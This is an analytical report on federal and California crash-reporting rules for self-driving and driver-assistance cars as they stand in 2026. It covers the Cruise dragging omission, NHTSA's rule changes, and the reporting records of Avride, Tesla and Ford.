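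When several companies are required to report the same crash, each must now either file a report or make sure that another has. NHTSA rejected this arrangement in 2021, partly because it would be hard to tell who had broken the rule if the one report left something out. The new wording partly addresses this by still requiring a company to file if it knows something materially different from what the other reported. Under this wording, if Cruise's report had omitted the dragging and General Motors knew about it, General Motors would have had to report it, provided that someone there had compared Cruise's report with what the company knew.

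The nine items that can require an update include the severity of the injuries, the car's movement before the crash and the narrative. The car's movement after the crash has no item of its own and belongs in the narrative, which must still cover events before, during and after the crash. Minor crashes in the monthly group never need an update. If the company later learns that one of these crashes sent someone to the hospital, a new five-day deadline starts.

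NHTSA kept the definition of a crash and the 30-second window for deciding whether the system was on. Companies can still be fined for failing to answer "timely, fully, or truthfully," and the maximum penalty rose slightly, to $27,874 per violation per day. The order now names 106 companies, down from about 114, and Cruise is no longer among them.

### Three crashes under both versions

| Crash | 2023 order | Current order |
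|---|---|---|
| A driver bumps a stopped robotaxi from behind, causing $600 of damage and no injuries | One report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A robotaxi scratches a bicycle while the cyclist is riding it, and nobody is hurt | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | One report within 5 days |
| The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023 | Report by October 3, update on October 12 | One report by October 7 |

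In the first crash, NHTSA loses a report that would rarely have been very useful. But whether the company has to file depends on its own estimate of the damage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, points out that a small collision can easily cost more than $1,000 when a car has sensors in its bodywork. If the bump cracked a sensor, the company would have to file. A company that did not want to file would have a reason to estimate low, and NHTSA would be unlikely to find out.

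The scratched bicycle is an unclear case because a vulnerable road user is a person, and the car touched only the bicycle. The 2023 order covered this case by counting anyone riding a vehicle that the crash damaged. The current order instead requires that a vehicle strike the person. A cautious company would treat contact with a moving bicycle as a strike and report it within five days. A company that read the rule literally would include the crash in its monthly report, because its car had hit something, but would not report it at all if the car were Level 2.

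The Cruise crash would fall under the five-day rule, since a vehicle struck a pedestrian and an ambulance took her away. Under today's order, Cruise would not have had to file the report that led to the criminal charge, which it filed on the afternoon of October 3, 2023, or the ten-day report, which also omitted the dragging. It would have had to file a single report by Saturday, October 7, and that report would still have had to describe the dragging.

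A later deadline does not fix the problem, which was that nobody who knew about the dragging made sure the report included it. Extra time might have helped, because the *Forbes* story would have been out before Cruise wrote its first report, but Cruise's ten-day report, filed after that story, still omitted the dragging.

The new order also removes a chance to catch such a mistake. Companies used to have to follow every one-day report with a second full report nine days later. Now a company updates its report only if it receives new information, and NHTSA notes on its web page that a company need not take further steps to gather any. The agency expects updates to only 4% of five-day ADS reports. It reasons that self-driving cars record so much that the first report can be detailed. That is true, but Cruise's first report was wrong even though the company had a complete recording.

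The maximum fine for the same omission would also be lower by almost half. Under the 2023 order, Cruise's two incomplete reports could have cost it up to $1,421,010 by the time it corrected them on November 3. Under the current order, one incomplete report filed on October 7 and corrected on November 3 would have been in violation for 27 days, with a maximum fine of $752,598.

### Why NHTSA gave up the one-day report

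NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), its justification to the White House budget office, gives several reasons for the change. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at all times, including weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies had also argued that the deadline made inaccurate reports more likely. And most companies contacted the agency on their own immediately after a particularly serious crash.

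In 2021 NHTSA kept the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes because evidence could disappear. If its investigators usually took several days to respond, that deadline did little to preserve evidence, and this is the agency's strongest reason for extending it to five days. NHTSA still considers the five-day deadline important and warns that valuable information could be lost if reports came later.

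The reliance on voluntary calls is weaker. Only "most" companies call, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so. Companies may also have made some of the earlier calls because they had to file a written report the next day anyway. Still, Waymo's same-day call about the Santa Monica crash shows that at least one company has kept up the practice under the longer deadline.

The Cruise case supports NHTSA on one point, because the agency already had the full video when the one-day report arrived and the report gave investigators nothing new. But the report committed Cruise to a written account that the order required to be full and truthful, and that account was the basis of the criminal charge. Cruise's phone briefing that morning had no required contents. A company can now talk to NHTSA for up to five days before it has to put its account on the form.

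The agency had better evidence for ending duplicate reports. It found that these reports had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that a second report concerned a crash they already knew about.

### The estimated workload

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published on March 4, estimates how much work the new version will create. The agency expects an average of 110 companies to be on the list over the next three years.

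| Report | Companies | Reports a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day | 43 | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, update | 43 | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, five-day | 67 | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, update | 67 | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 67 | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| New accounts | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 9,574 | 19,208 |

The previous estimate was 31,319 hours, so the workload appears to have fallen by 39%. Part of that reduction is real, because 5,639 hours of it came from tasks that NHTSA abolished.

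NHTSA now expects almost seven times as many crashes a year as it forecast in December 2021, when it predicted 1,000 Level 2 reports and 350 ADS reports. Its estimate of the total hours spent on reporting can fall only because it allows two hours for each report: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. NHTSA also assumed two hours for a one-day report in September 2021, before the Alliance persuaded it that eight was more accurate. At eight hours each, the 9,574 reports would take 76,592 hours, more than twice the old total.

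NHTSA says companies have become faster at reporting after more than five years of experience. That is plausible for robotaxi operators, whose cars send them the data. The Alliance strongly disagrees that it is true of carmakers, because they have to check every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. It says manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year of deaths, injuries and property damage under the early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022. Not all of those involved cars with Level 2 systems.

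Checking 18,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take 4,500 hours. Adding that to NHTSA's figure gives 23,708 hours, still well below the old estimate. The trade group is right that NHTSA left out some work, but the omission alone does not show that the burden has grown. The two-hour figure matters much more. The agency defended it in May by saying that many of the reports it has reviewed are straightforward.

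NHTSA estimates that its analysts need only about 15 minutes per report for three out of every four reports. An analyst can spot an alarming narrative in that time but is unlikely to notice what a well-written one leaves out.

### The 14 comments and NHTSA's reply

NHTSA needs the budget office's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to keep collecting the reports, and must renew it every three years. The March notice opened 60 days for comments. NHTSA received 14, four of them from one person. The others came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Consumer Reports, the transportation departments of Texas and Virginia, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, the Alliance, and several smaller organizations and individuals. Most supported the renewal but wanted changes.

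NHTSA replied on May 26 and changed nothing. It had finished rewriting the order only a year before, and it said most of the proposals would alter the order's scope and nature. Commenters also pressed it on its definition of notice and on mileage, but it kept the definition and declined to collect mileage.

The Alliance asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. For the Cruise crash, this would have moved the deadline from Saturday, October 7, to Tuesday, October 10, because of the weekend and a federal holiday. NHTSA answered that a company can file early to avoid working on a weekend and correct details later in an update. Companies had managed with one day for the most serious crashes, and NHTSA had just given them four more, so the request was minor and NHTSA had good reason to refuse it.

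The trade group's biggest request was to end Level 2 reporting. It argued that the driver of such a car remains responsible and that the technology is becoming ordinary. By its count, a common form of Level 2 assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. It said that NHTSA would still have its recall powers, consumer complaints and the early-warning reports.

NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. In its justification to the budget office, it answered the point about other sources more directly, saying that early-warning reports still do not identify cars with these systems. The order was meant to fill that gap, among others, and the spread of Level 2 makes it larger. That growth is a fair reason to simplify each report or raise the threshold for serious crashes, but a poor reason to stop collecting reports.

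The Alliance also proposed counting a crash only if the system had been on in the 5 seconds before it, as a European rule does. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in that time. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover from system to driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. A 5-second window would miss a crash by a driver who was still confused 10 seconds after taking over. NHTSA also wanted to keep new reports comparable with old ones.

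**Minor crashes and near misses.** The trade group wanted to drop every ADS crash with less than $1,000 of damage, while other commenters wanted NHTSA to collect near misses and cases in which the system avoided a crash. The agency refused both requests. After reviewing thousands of reports, it had concluded that minor collisions were less likely to provide useful information, and reporting near misses would add to companies' work.

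In the investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, Cruise eventually identified 1,113 conflicts, of which crash reports could have revealed only the five collisions. Still, four reports were enough to start the investigation, which uncovered the rest. NHTSA's approach works if the agency follows up on reports, but it gives little warning about an unsafe system that has not yet crashed.

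Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics on behalf of Robo Shepherd. NHTSA declined to add more detailed categories for the conditions in which a car was operating, saying they would complicate the form and that it could ask for such details during an investigation. California's disengagement reports also lacked detailed categories, so researchers invented their own. This was a serious flaw in California's data because people used it mainly for research, but it is less serious in the federal system, which is meant to find individual crashes to investigate.

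Some commenters wanted someone other than the company to check the reports. Their ideas included tamper-proof electronic records and outside reviewers who would approve data in real time. NHTSA answered that such requirements amounted to design standards, which were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that checking would delay the reports and add to the burden. It also said that it does not rely entirely on what companies tell it. It compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and investigates when it sees a reason to.

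The risk of delay is a persuasive reason not to check a report before the company files it. The order deliberately accepts unverified allegations so that NHTSA hears of a crash while the evidence is fresh. But that reasoning does not apply to evidence that arrives with the report or shortly afterwards. San Francisco had proposed that Cruise give the CPUC complete video after a crash, and a federal version of that rule would not delay reports, since a robotaxi's operator usually has the recording within hours. Under the current order, NHTSA has to ask for the video. It asked after the Cruise crash because a pedestrian had been badly hurt, but it might not ask when the narrative describes something routine.

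Police records and news stories also would not have exposed Cruise's omission at first. They can show that a company failed to report a crash, but they rarely show what the car's software did. Early news stories about the Cruise crash did not mention the second movement.

The Alliance said it would support national collection of crash data if states and cities could not require separate reports. NHTSA acknowledged that some states duplicate or add to its requirements. It said consistent federal rules would help replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and encouraged states to align their reports with its own. But it did not claim that the order overrides state rules, and it declined to change the order to avoid overlap.

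States have a practical reason to keep collecting their own reports. NHTSA told commenters that federal law prevents it from giving state governments the parts of a report that a company has properly claimed as confidential. A state that relied on the federal order would see the same redacted version as the public, even for a crash on its own streets involving a company it had licensed.

### Where the order stands in December 2026

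The order runs until April 24, 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment. The budget office last approved the reports under the Paperwork Reduction Act on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA described them as a "currently approved" collection in its March 2026 notice, but as "previously approved" in its May notice, which asked for a reinstatement. The approval therefore seems to have lapsed between the two notices.

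Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a company accused of missing a report that spring could have cited the lapse as a defense. Most companies seem to have kept filing anyway, since the data on NHTSA's website run to May 15, 2026. The second round of comments closed in late June. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the budget office's decision, but approval is likely because the office had approved earlier versions that NHTSA considered more burdensome, and most commenters supported the renewal.

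NHTSA has also been planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation, under regulation identifier number (RIN) 2127-AM63. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, an undated law-firm alert that gives the 2023 version's expiry date of April 2026, reported that the agency would publish a proposal in November. In May 2026 NHTSA still described the rule as planned and wrote of what would happen "if" it published a proposal. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

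The Alliance also wants a regulation, at least in principle. It argued that NHTSA should formally propose a system covering most new cars and take public comment on it, rather than impose it by order. This objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to the changes the industry liked, which NHTSA also made without a formal proposal. A regulation would be harder for a later administration to loosen or tighten. It would also reopen most of the arguments that NHTSA set aside in May, when it said it would keep considering the 30-second window as it worked on the rule.

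Congress could go further than NHTSA and bar states from collecting their own crash reports, as the trade group wants. It does not appear to have enacted a self-driving law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. For now, the federal order applies in addition to any state reporting requirements. California rewrote its requirements in the same spring that NHTSA was defending the shorter federal list.

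## California's new reporting rules of 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted its biggest revision of the self-driving rules since 2018. Companies must now report on the cars they run commercially as well as on their test cars, and they no longer file an annual disengagement report. The department can also restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. It had issued a first draft in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025. In December 2025, after public comment, it rewrote many of the reporting rules along lines the industry had asked for.

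### Who reports what, and when

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets the rules for test cars, and a second *Order to Adopt* sets them for deployed cars.

| Report | Test cars | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | By the federal deadlines | By the federal deadlines |
| System failures that made a human take over | Monthly, for cars with a safety driver | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilized cars | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
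| Hard braking | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven by the ADS | Monthly | Quarterly |

The regulations took effect on the day the DMV adopted them, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. The collision rule applied from that day. The other reports on test cars began 120 days later, on August 26. For deployed cars, the first quarterly reports cover July to September 2026. A company with nothing to report must file a statement saying so, a requirement that NHTSA dropped from its own rules in 2025.

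### Collisions

California no longer uses its own collision form. For any crash in the state, a company now sends the DMV the same report that the General Order requires it to send NHTSA. If NHTSA rescinds the order, companies must keep reporting to California as the June 2025 version requires.

The new rules close a gap that the Cruise crash exposed. In October 2023 Cruise did not have to give the state a narrative of the crash, because its car was operating under a deployment permit. Today the company would have to send the DMV one within five days, including what the car did after the impact. It must also send the "full content" of the report, including any confidential parts that NHTSA cannot pass on to states.

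The drawback is that the DMV will learn of fewer minor crashes involving test cars. Companies had to file the old form after a crash that caused any damage, but the federal order exempts a crash with no more than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle ran into the self-driving car. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly briefing, though many of them may have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

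The public may also see less than it did when the department posted the collision forms online. Under the new rules, a company that considers part of a submission confidential supplies a redacted version, which "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law.

Anything a company leaves out of its federal report will also be missing from the DMV's copy. If Cruise had sent the DMV its one-day report in 2023, the department would have received an account that left out the dragging. The DMV can now demand more information, including video, photographs, software versions and a list of similar incidents, and it can suspend a company that does not respond. The 2025 proposal set fixed deadlines for these answers, but companies called them too short, and the department now asks for a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. It can set a shorter deadline when it suspects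 an imminent hazard, for example after a death or a serious injury.

California still has to request the footage, which may not exist because the state sets no minimum for recording after a collision. Cruise's car dragged the woman after the collision.

### What replaced the disengagement report

The California DMV's 2025 proposal would have kept and expanded the disengagement report. Companies objected that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons, and asked to report system failures instead. The department agreed in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its final statement, it justified the change by saying that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In 2018 it had defended them as useful to researchers and the public.

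The change seems to have left a gap of nearly nine months for which the rules require neither annual nor monthly reports. The last annual report covered the year to November 2025. The DMV repealed the annual requirement in April 2026, before the next report was due, and the monthly reports on test cars began in late August.

The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company reports one when the test driver takes over in response. Suppose that on September 17, 2026, a test car's software crashes as the car reaches road works on a San Francisco street, and the safety driver steers around the cones. The two kinds of report would have treated this invented event as follows:

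| | Old disengagement report | New system-failure report |
|---|---|---|
| Due | January 1, 2027 | October 15, 2026 |
| Time | Date | Date and time of day |
| Place | "Street" | Coordinates, to within about 11 meters |
| Who ended the automated driving | Test driver | Not asked, since it is always the test driver |
| Cause | A description in the company's own words | A category from the DMV's list, such as a software issue, and a plain-language description |

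The new entry is better because it arrives 11 weeks sooner, researchers can map it, and they no longer have to invent their own categories of cause.

A harder case is a car that drives badly while all its parts are working. Suppose the software had been running normally but steered toward the cones because it misjudged which lane was open. The old definition covered the driver's takeover, since safe operation required it. The new one covers it only if the misjudgment is a "malfunction". The DMV's list of causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that it wants such cases reported. But a company could argue that the software did what its engineers had written it to do, as Cruise's software did on the night of the crash.

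Under the new rule, companies must report every system failure. They can no longer replay a failure in simulation and omit it because the simulation predicts the car would have been fine.

It does not fix the problem with rates, because companies still report their miles without the type of road.

### Stalled cars and hard braking

An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless car that cannot continue. To count, the car must need someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The company reports the time, the place, the speed limit, how long the car stood there, what the company tried first and how the car finally moved. It must also state whether the car:

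- was on rail tracks
- blocked an emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station
- interfered with the scene of an emergency
- was within 50 meters of another of the company's cars that had stalled at the same time

These questions cover much of what San Francisco complained about in 2023.

The definition seems to leave out a car that starts again on advice from a remote assistant, a person who can guide the ADS but does not drive the car. Cruise's count of its own incidents also left out these cases. The DMV may interpret the definition more broadly, because a company can give a remote assistant's command as an answer when explaining how the car moved.

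The gap could be large. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Assembly briefing reports that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count. A rule that counted every stop of two minutes or more would have included them all.

The braking rule applies when a test car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second. It covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. NHTSA investigated Cruise for needless hard braking, which can cause rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Regular reports could reveal such a defect before it causes a crash.

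The department narrowed this rule after the comments because it thought reports of harmless or even prudent braking could mislead the public. It also dropped a requirement to explain the causes of each event, which companies would have had to do by hand. These are fair reasons to leave out gentle stops, but not to exempt deployed cars, which carry the public. For example, the rule would not require a report of Waymo's braking in Santa Monica, because the car was deployed and in a 25-mile-per-hour zone.

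Companies must still submit a year of braking data when they apply to deploy a car, along with their collisions and, for Levels 4 and 5, their immobilizations. The numbers therefore have a direct use in the application, but companies also have a reason to keep them low.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, which it had to request from Cruise in August 2023. It can also restrict the areas, road types, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a person in the car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed limits, which the regulation does not mention but does not rule out. A company can get a restriction lifted by showing how it has dealt with the problem.

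The DMV does not mention Cruise in that announcement or in its reasons for the restrictions. Its *Notice of Proposed Action* refers only to incidents that "do not require a full suspension of the permit". Assembly staff wrote that the new tools mirror the voluntary steps the department took with Cruise. The resemblance is obvious, and the new tools are probably linked to the Cruise case.

Restrictions may take effect more slowly than the voluntary cut did, because the department must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating.

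The DMV must now find an imminent hazard to suspend a company immediately on safety grounds. In 2023 it could suspend Cruise's deployment permit immediately by finding that the company's cars were "not safe for the public's operation". Cruise could have disputed a finding of imminent hazard, because it estimated that dangerous collisions of this kind were very rare. The DMV can still suspend a company immediately for misrepresenting safety information. It can also suspend a company on 30 days' notice for misleading information in any submission, including data reports.

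Together these changes give companies more reason to be honest about crashes than they had in 2023. A company that fully describes a bad crash can now hope that the DMV will shrink its fleet or require a safety driver instead of taking away its permit, which it still risks losing if it hides the worst part. The rules do not guarantee leniency, though, and companies will not know how much disclosure helps until the DMV handles its next serious case.

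### Traffic notices and emergency zones

Several of the new duties come from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law passed in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. These duties took effect on July 1, 2026.

Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* calls these notices citations, but they carry no set fine or other penalty. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data.

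Here too, the DMV often depends on the company. An officer who writes a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to the company's representative, and only the company has to forward it. According to the Assembly briefing, it is unclear how police could check that the notice arrived. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy every time would be a simple fix.

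The law also requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. During the December blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Cars must have a two-way voice link so that officials at the scene can reach remote staff within 30 seconds.

Emergency officials can also declare an area closed to self-driving cars. Within two minutes of the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so a car stuck in traffic could take longer to leave. Under the definition in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), cars could not operate in the area until the emergency agency allowed them back. Companies objected that this went beyond the law, and the DMV instead adopted the law's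 wording, which has officials set a duration that they can extend. According to the DMV's announcement, a violation can lead to a restriction or a suspension.

### Objections and the Assembly hearing

Companies must now submit a safety case to the DMV, a structured argument with evidence that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. Commenters objected that the department's version went further than industry definitions, but it rejected the complaint, according to Covington. They also worried that outside experts reviewing these documents would see trade secrets, and the DMV replied that it would bind the experts by contract.

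The safety case has to describe how a company tells its own staff and outsiders about a crash, collects the data and investigates. Cruise failed at much of this in October 2023. A written process might have made one person responsible for mentioning the dragging, though it would not have forced anyone to do so. The DMV attributes these elements to industry best practice, not to Cruise.

Covington notes that the new reports overlap with federal ones. For collisions, the DMV largely avoided duplication by adopting the content of the federal reports. The other reports have no federal equivalent under the General Order, so dropping them would have left the state without the information they contain.

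San Francisco objected that the DMV had conceded too often. The DMV had proposed a signal, visible from outside the car, to show whether the ADS was on and whether the car would stay stopped. It settled for an indicator inside the cabin, arguing that federal regulators have authority over vehicle design. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, replied that the law did not require the DMV to drop the external signal and that dropping it made emergency work more dangerous. The Teamsters union threatened to sue over the rules, which also open the state to driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds.

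The Assembly's transportation committee scheduled a hearing on the regulations for June 8, 2026. In a briefing, its staff welcomed the new powers as "less draconian" than suspension, but questioned what a notice of noncompliance would achieve without a penalty. They also discussed the remote staff who help the cars. The DMV had confirmed that a foreign driver's license is enough for this work, so companies can have it done abroad. Remote drivers of ordinary robotaxis also have no limit on their hours, unlike taxi drivers. The regulations would not routinely show whether location or working hours matter, because the immobilization report does not require companies to say where the remote staff were or how long they had been working.

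### The CPUC, Texas and Arizona

The DMV's rules leave the CPUC's requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to Covington. The commission is reviewing its passenger-service rules separately, and in 2026 it published a proposed decision on one part of that review, Track 1A. Crash reporting is a good candidate for revision because the commission's one-day deadline dates from November 2024, before NHTSA and the DMV moved to five days. If that deadline still applies, a robotaxi company's crash report is due to the CPUC four days before the same report is due to NHTSA or the DMV.

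Texas and Arizona require much less than California. Neither appears to require regular reports on crashes, stalled cars, hard braking or miles. In Arizona, a company certifies that its driverless cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop after a failure, and it gives the police a plan for dealing with them. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorization for commercial driverless service, but the state also relies largely on companies' own statements. Both states therefore depend mainly on the public version of the federal reports for crash data. According to the Assembly briefing, the federal reports since 2021 include 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, the three highest state totals.

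## Reports from other companies, and what the data can show

Texas appears to require no regular crash reports from self-driving companies, so federal regulators have to rely on the federal reports there, without help from a state regulator. In 2026, crash reports from Avride, a developer whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, led to a federal investigation and then a recall. Other companies have a worse reporting record since the Cruise crash. Tesla filed many reports months late and hid its accounts of its robotaxi crashes, and Ford learned of a fatal crash from social media.

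### Avride: from crash reports to a recall

Avride opened its Dallas service to the public on December 3, 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat of every car. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of the company, the first stage of a formal investigation. The opening record, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites crash reports under the General Order as the reason and lists no complaints from the public. The evaluation covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, in a fleet of about 200 cars, that caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

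On its own, a report of this kind looks like an ordinary fender bender. NHTSA reviewed video of all 16 crashes and saw Avride's cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for slow or stopped traffic, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. It wrote that the system may have shown "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Most of these crashes would probably have been too minor to require a report if they had involved a Level 2 system, which is a good argument for the lower threshold for an ADS.

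The narratives also helped NHTSA exclude crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Avride's account of a February 2026 collision in Dallas in which a pickup truck ran a red light. NHTSA did not cite Avride's report of that crash, number 31101-14065, but did cite 31101-14066.

Avride describes what happened next in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the form it used to notify NHTSA of the recall.

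| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5 to March 26 | Avride releases three software updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways moves |
| April 27 | The last of the three reaches every car |
| May 6 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| June 26 | NHTSA sends Avride detailed questions |
| August 7 | Avride answers |
| August 13 | Avride's safety board decides to report a defect |
| August 19 | Avride files a recall of 223 vehicles |

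Avride finished the main repair nine days before the investigation began, so NHTSA's investigation did not prompt it. The investigation did create a public record of the defect and make Avride review the crashes together, alongside its own records of disengagements and near misses, which the federal reports do not include. Avride added a collision warning for its operators in a July update, possibly because of NHTSA's questions, though it does not say so.

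The recall deals with only part of what NHTSA saw on the videos. It covers cars that veered, merged or changed lanes without leaving enough room, but not cars that failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit objects in their own lane.

The official records also differ on some basic facts. Avride says NHTSA cited 21 incidents when it opened the case, five more than the opening record shows. NHTSA may have added the other five when it sent its questions. Avride recalled all software older than its July 14 release, while NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), the agency's acknowledgment of the recall, limits the defect to versions older than the first January update. Avride's wider definition fits the dates better, because Avride lists incidents reported as late as April.

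### Tesla's late reports

Avride's reports were useful partly because they reached NHTSA within weeks, while Tesla's often took longer. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query, an inquiry into whether a company is following the rules, after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others one by one. Tesla told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

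NHTSA wanted to know what caused the delays in Tesla's crash reports, how extensive they were and what Tesla had done about them (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). It sent its questions in a letter of October 10 that lists more than 100 reports (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*). Tesla had to state when it first received notice of each crash and explain the delay. It also had to list every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected its reporting. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to *The Independent*, had killed four people.

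Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on whether the crash data reached the company. Data that a company receives from its cars counts as notice, even if nobody has checked it. If a car sent a record of an air bag deployment to Tesla's servers in January, but the software failed to flag it until June, then on a literal reading Tesla had notice in January and its report was five months late. If the car's communication module had failed, so the record never left the car, Tesla would have had no notice until it heard some other way. NHTSA's preliminary information pointed to problems with communication modules in at least some cases, so the answer may differ among the 100 or so reports.

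At $27,874 per report per day, a company that filed 100 reports 50 days late would reach the legal maximum penalty of about $139 million. Cruise's two incomplete reports could have cost it about $1.4 million. The rules therefore allow a much heavier penalty for reporting failures across a whole fleet than for one false account of a serious crash.

Tesla sent its first answers on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked information secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could copy its methods and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to damage its brand. Some of this request is reasonable, because the answers include vehicle identification numbers and details of Tesla's software. But Tesla also explains in them why the public data on its crashes was incomplete for months, and anyone who used that data has a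 fair interest in knowing why.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or announced a penalty by early December 2026, more than 15 months after opening it. Cruise settled with the agency within a year of its crash.

A separate investigation suggests how late reports can do harm. It examines how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name, copes with glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that limits in Tesla's internal data and labeling could have led the company to report too few crashes in these conditions. One such crash killed someone on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it 212 days later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see well.

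That sequence suggests that the reporting staff and the engineers learned of the crash, or of its importance, at about the same time. If so, the delay may have set back Tesla's work on the defect by seven months, as well as leaving NHTSA uninformed. The reports eventually led to an investigation, but more slowly than the order intends. NHTSA opened the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, in October 2024, after four crash reports. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis.

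### Ford, and the crashes a company never hears about

The problem in Ford's case is harder to fix because a company can report a crash weeks after it happens without breaking the rule. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) examines two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On February 24, 2024, one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour on an interstate in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit a stopped car at 72 miles per hour in a Philadelphia work zone and pushed it into a second, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

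Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports (2026), which cites the NTSB's findings. It learned of the fatal Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company, although the order is meant to have carmakers inform the federal government of crashes.

One of the programs Ford used to collect data from its cars recorded the San Antonio car's speed, driving mode changes and hands-off alerts until about five and a half minutes before the crash. But Ford had designed these programs to study how BlueCruise performed, and they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag deployment. The order requires a company to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so Ford was not required to find out any sooner.

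According to ArcaMax, Ford's spokesperson stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and pointed to alcohol as a key factor. The spokesperson was defending the system, and these remarks don't cover how Ford learns about crashes.

The NTSB found that carmakers differ in how many crashes they report and how they learn of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data is probably not comprehensive. In announcing these findings, the NTSB also linked the problem to compliance with the order, since a company cannot report a crash it does not know about.

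The order gives carmakers a bad incentive because it rewards those that don't collect crash data. Tesla collects a great deal of crash data from its cars, so it has to report many crashes and can face a penalty when its system breaks down. A carmaker that collects none looks safer in the published counts and faces no penalty. This does not prove that any company has avoided collecting crash data for this reason.

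Consumer Reports proposed that NHTSA close the gap by changing its definition of notice, so that a manufacturer with the technical ability to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance would have a duty to identify crashes and report them. NHTSA replied in May 2026 that its definition already covers information from any source and in any form, and kept it. That doesn't answer the objection, because the definition applies to information a company has received, and Consumer Reports was concerned about information that companies could receive but don't.

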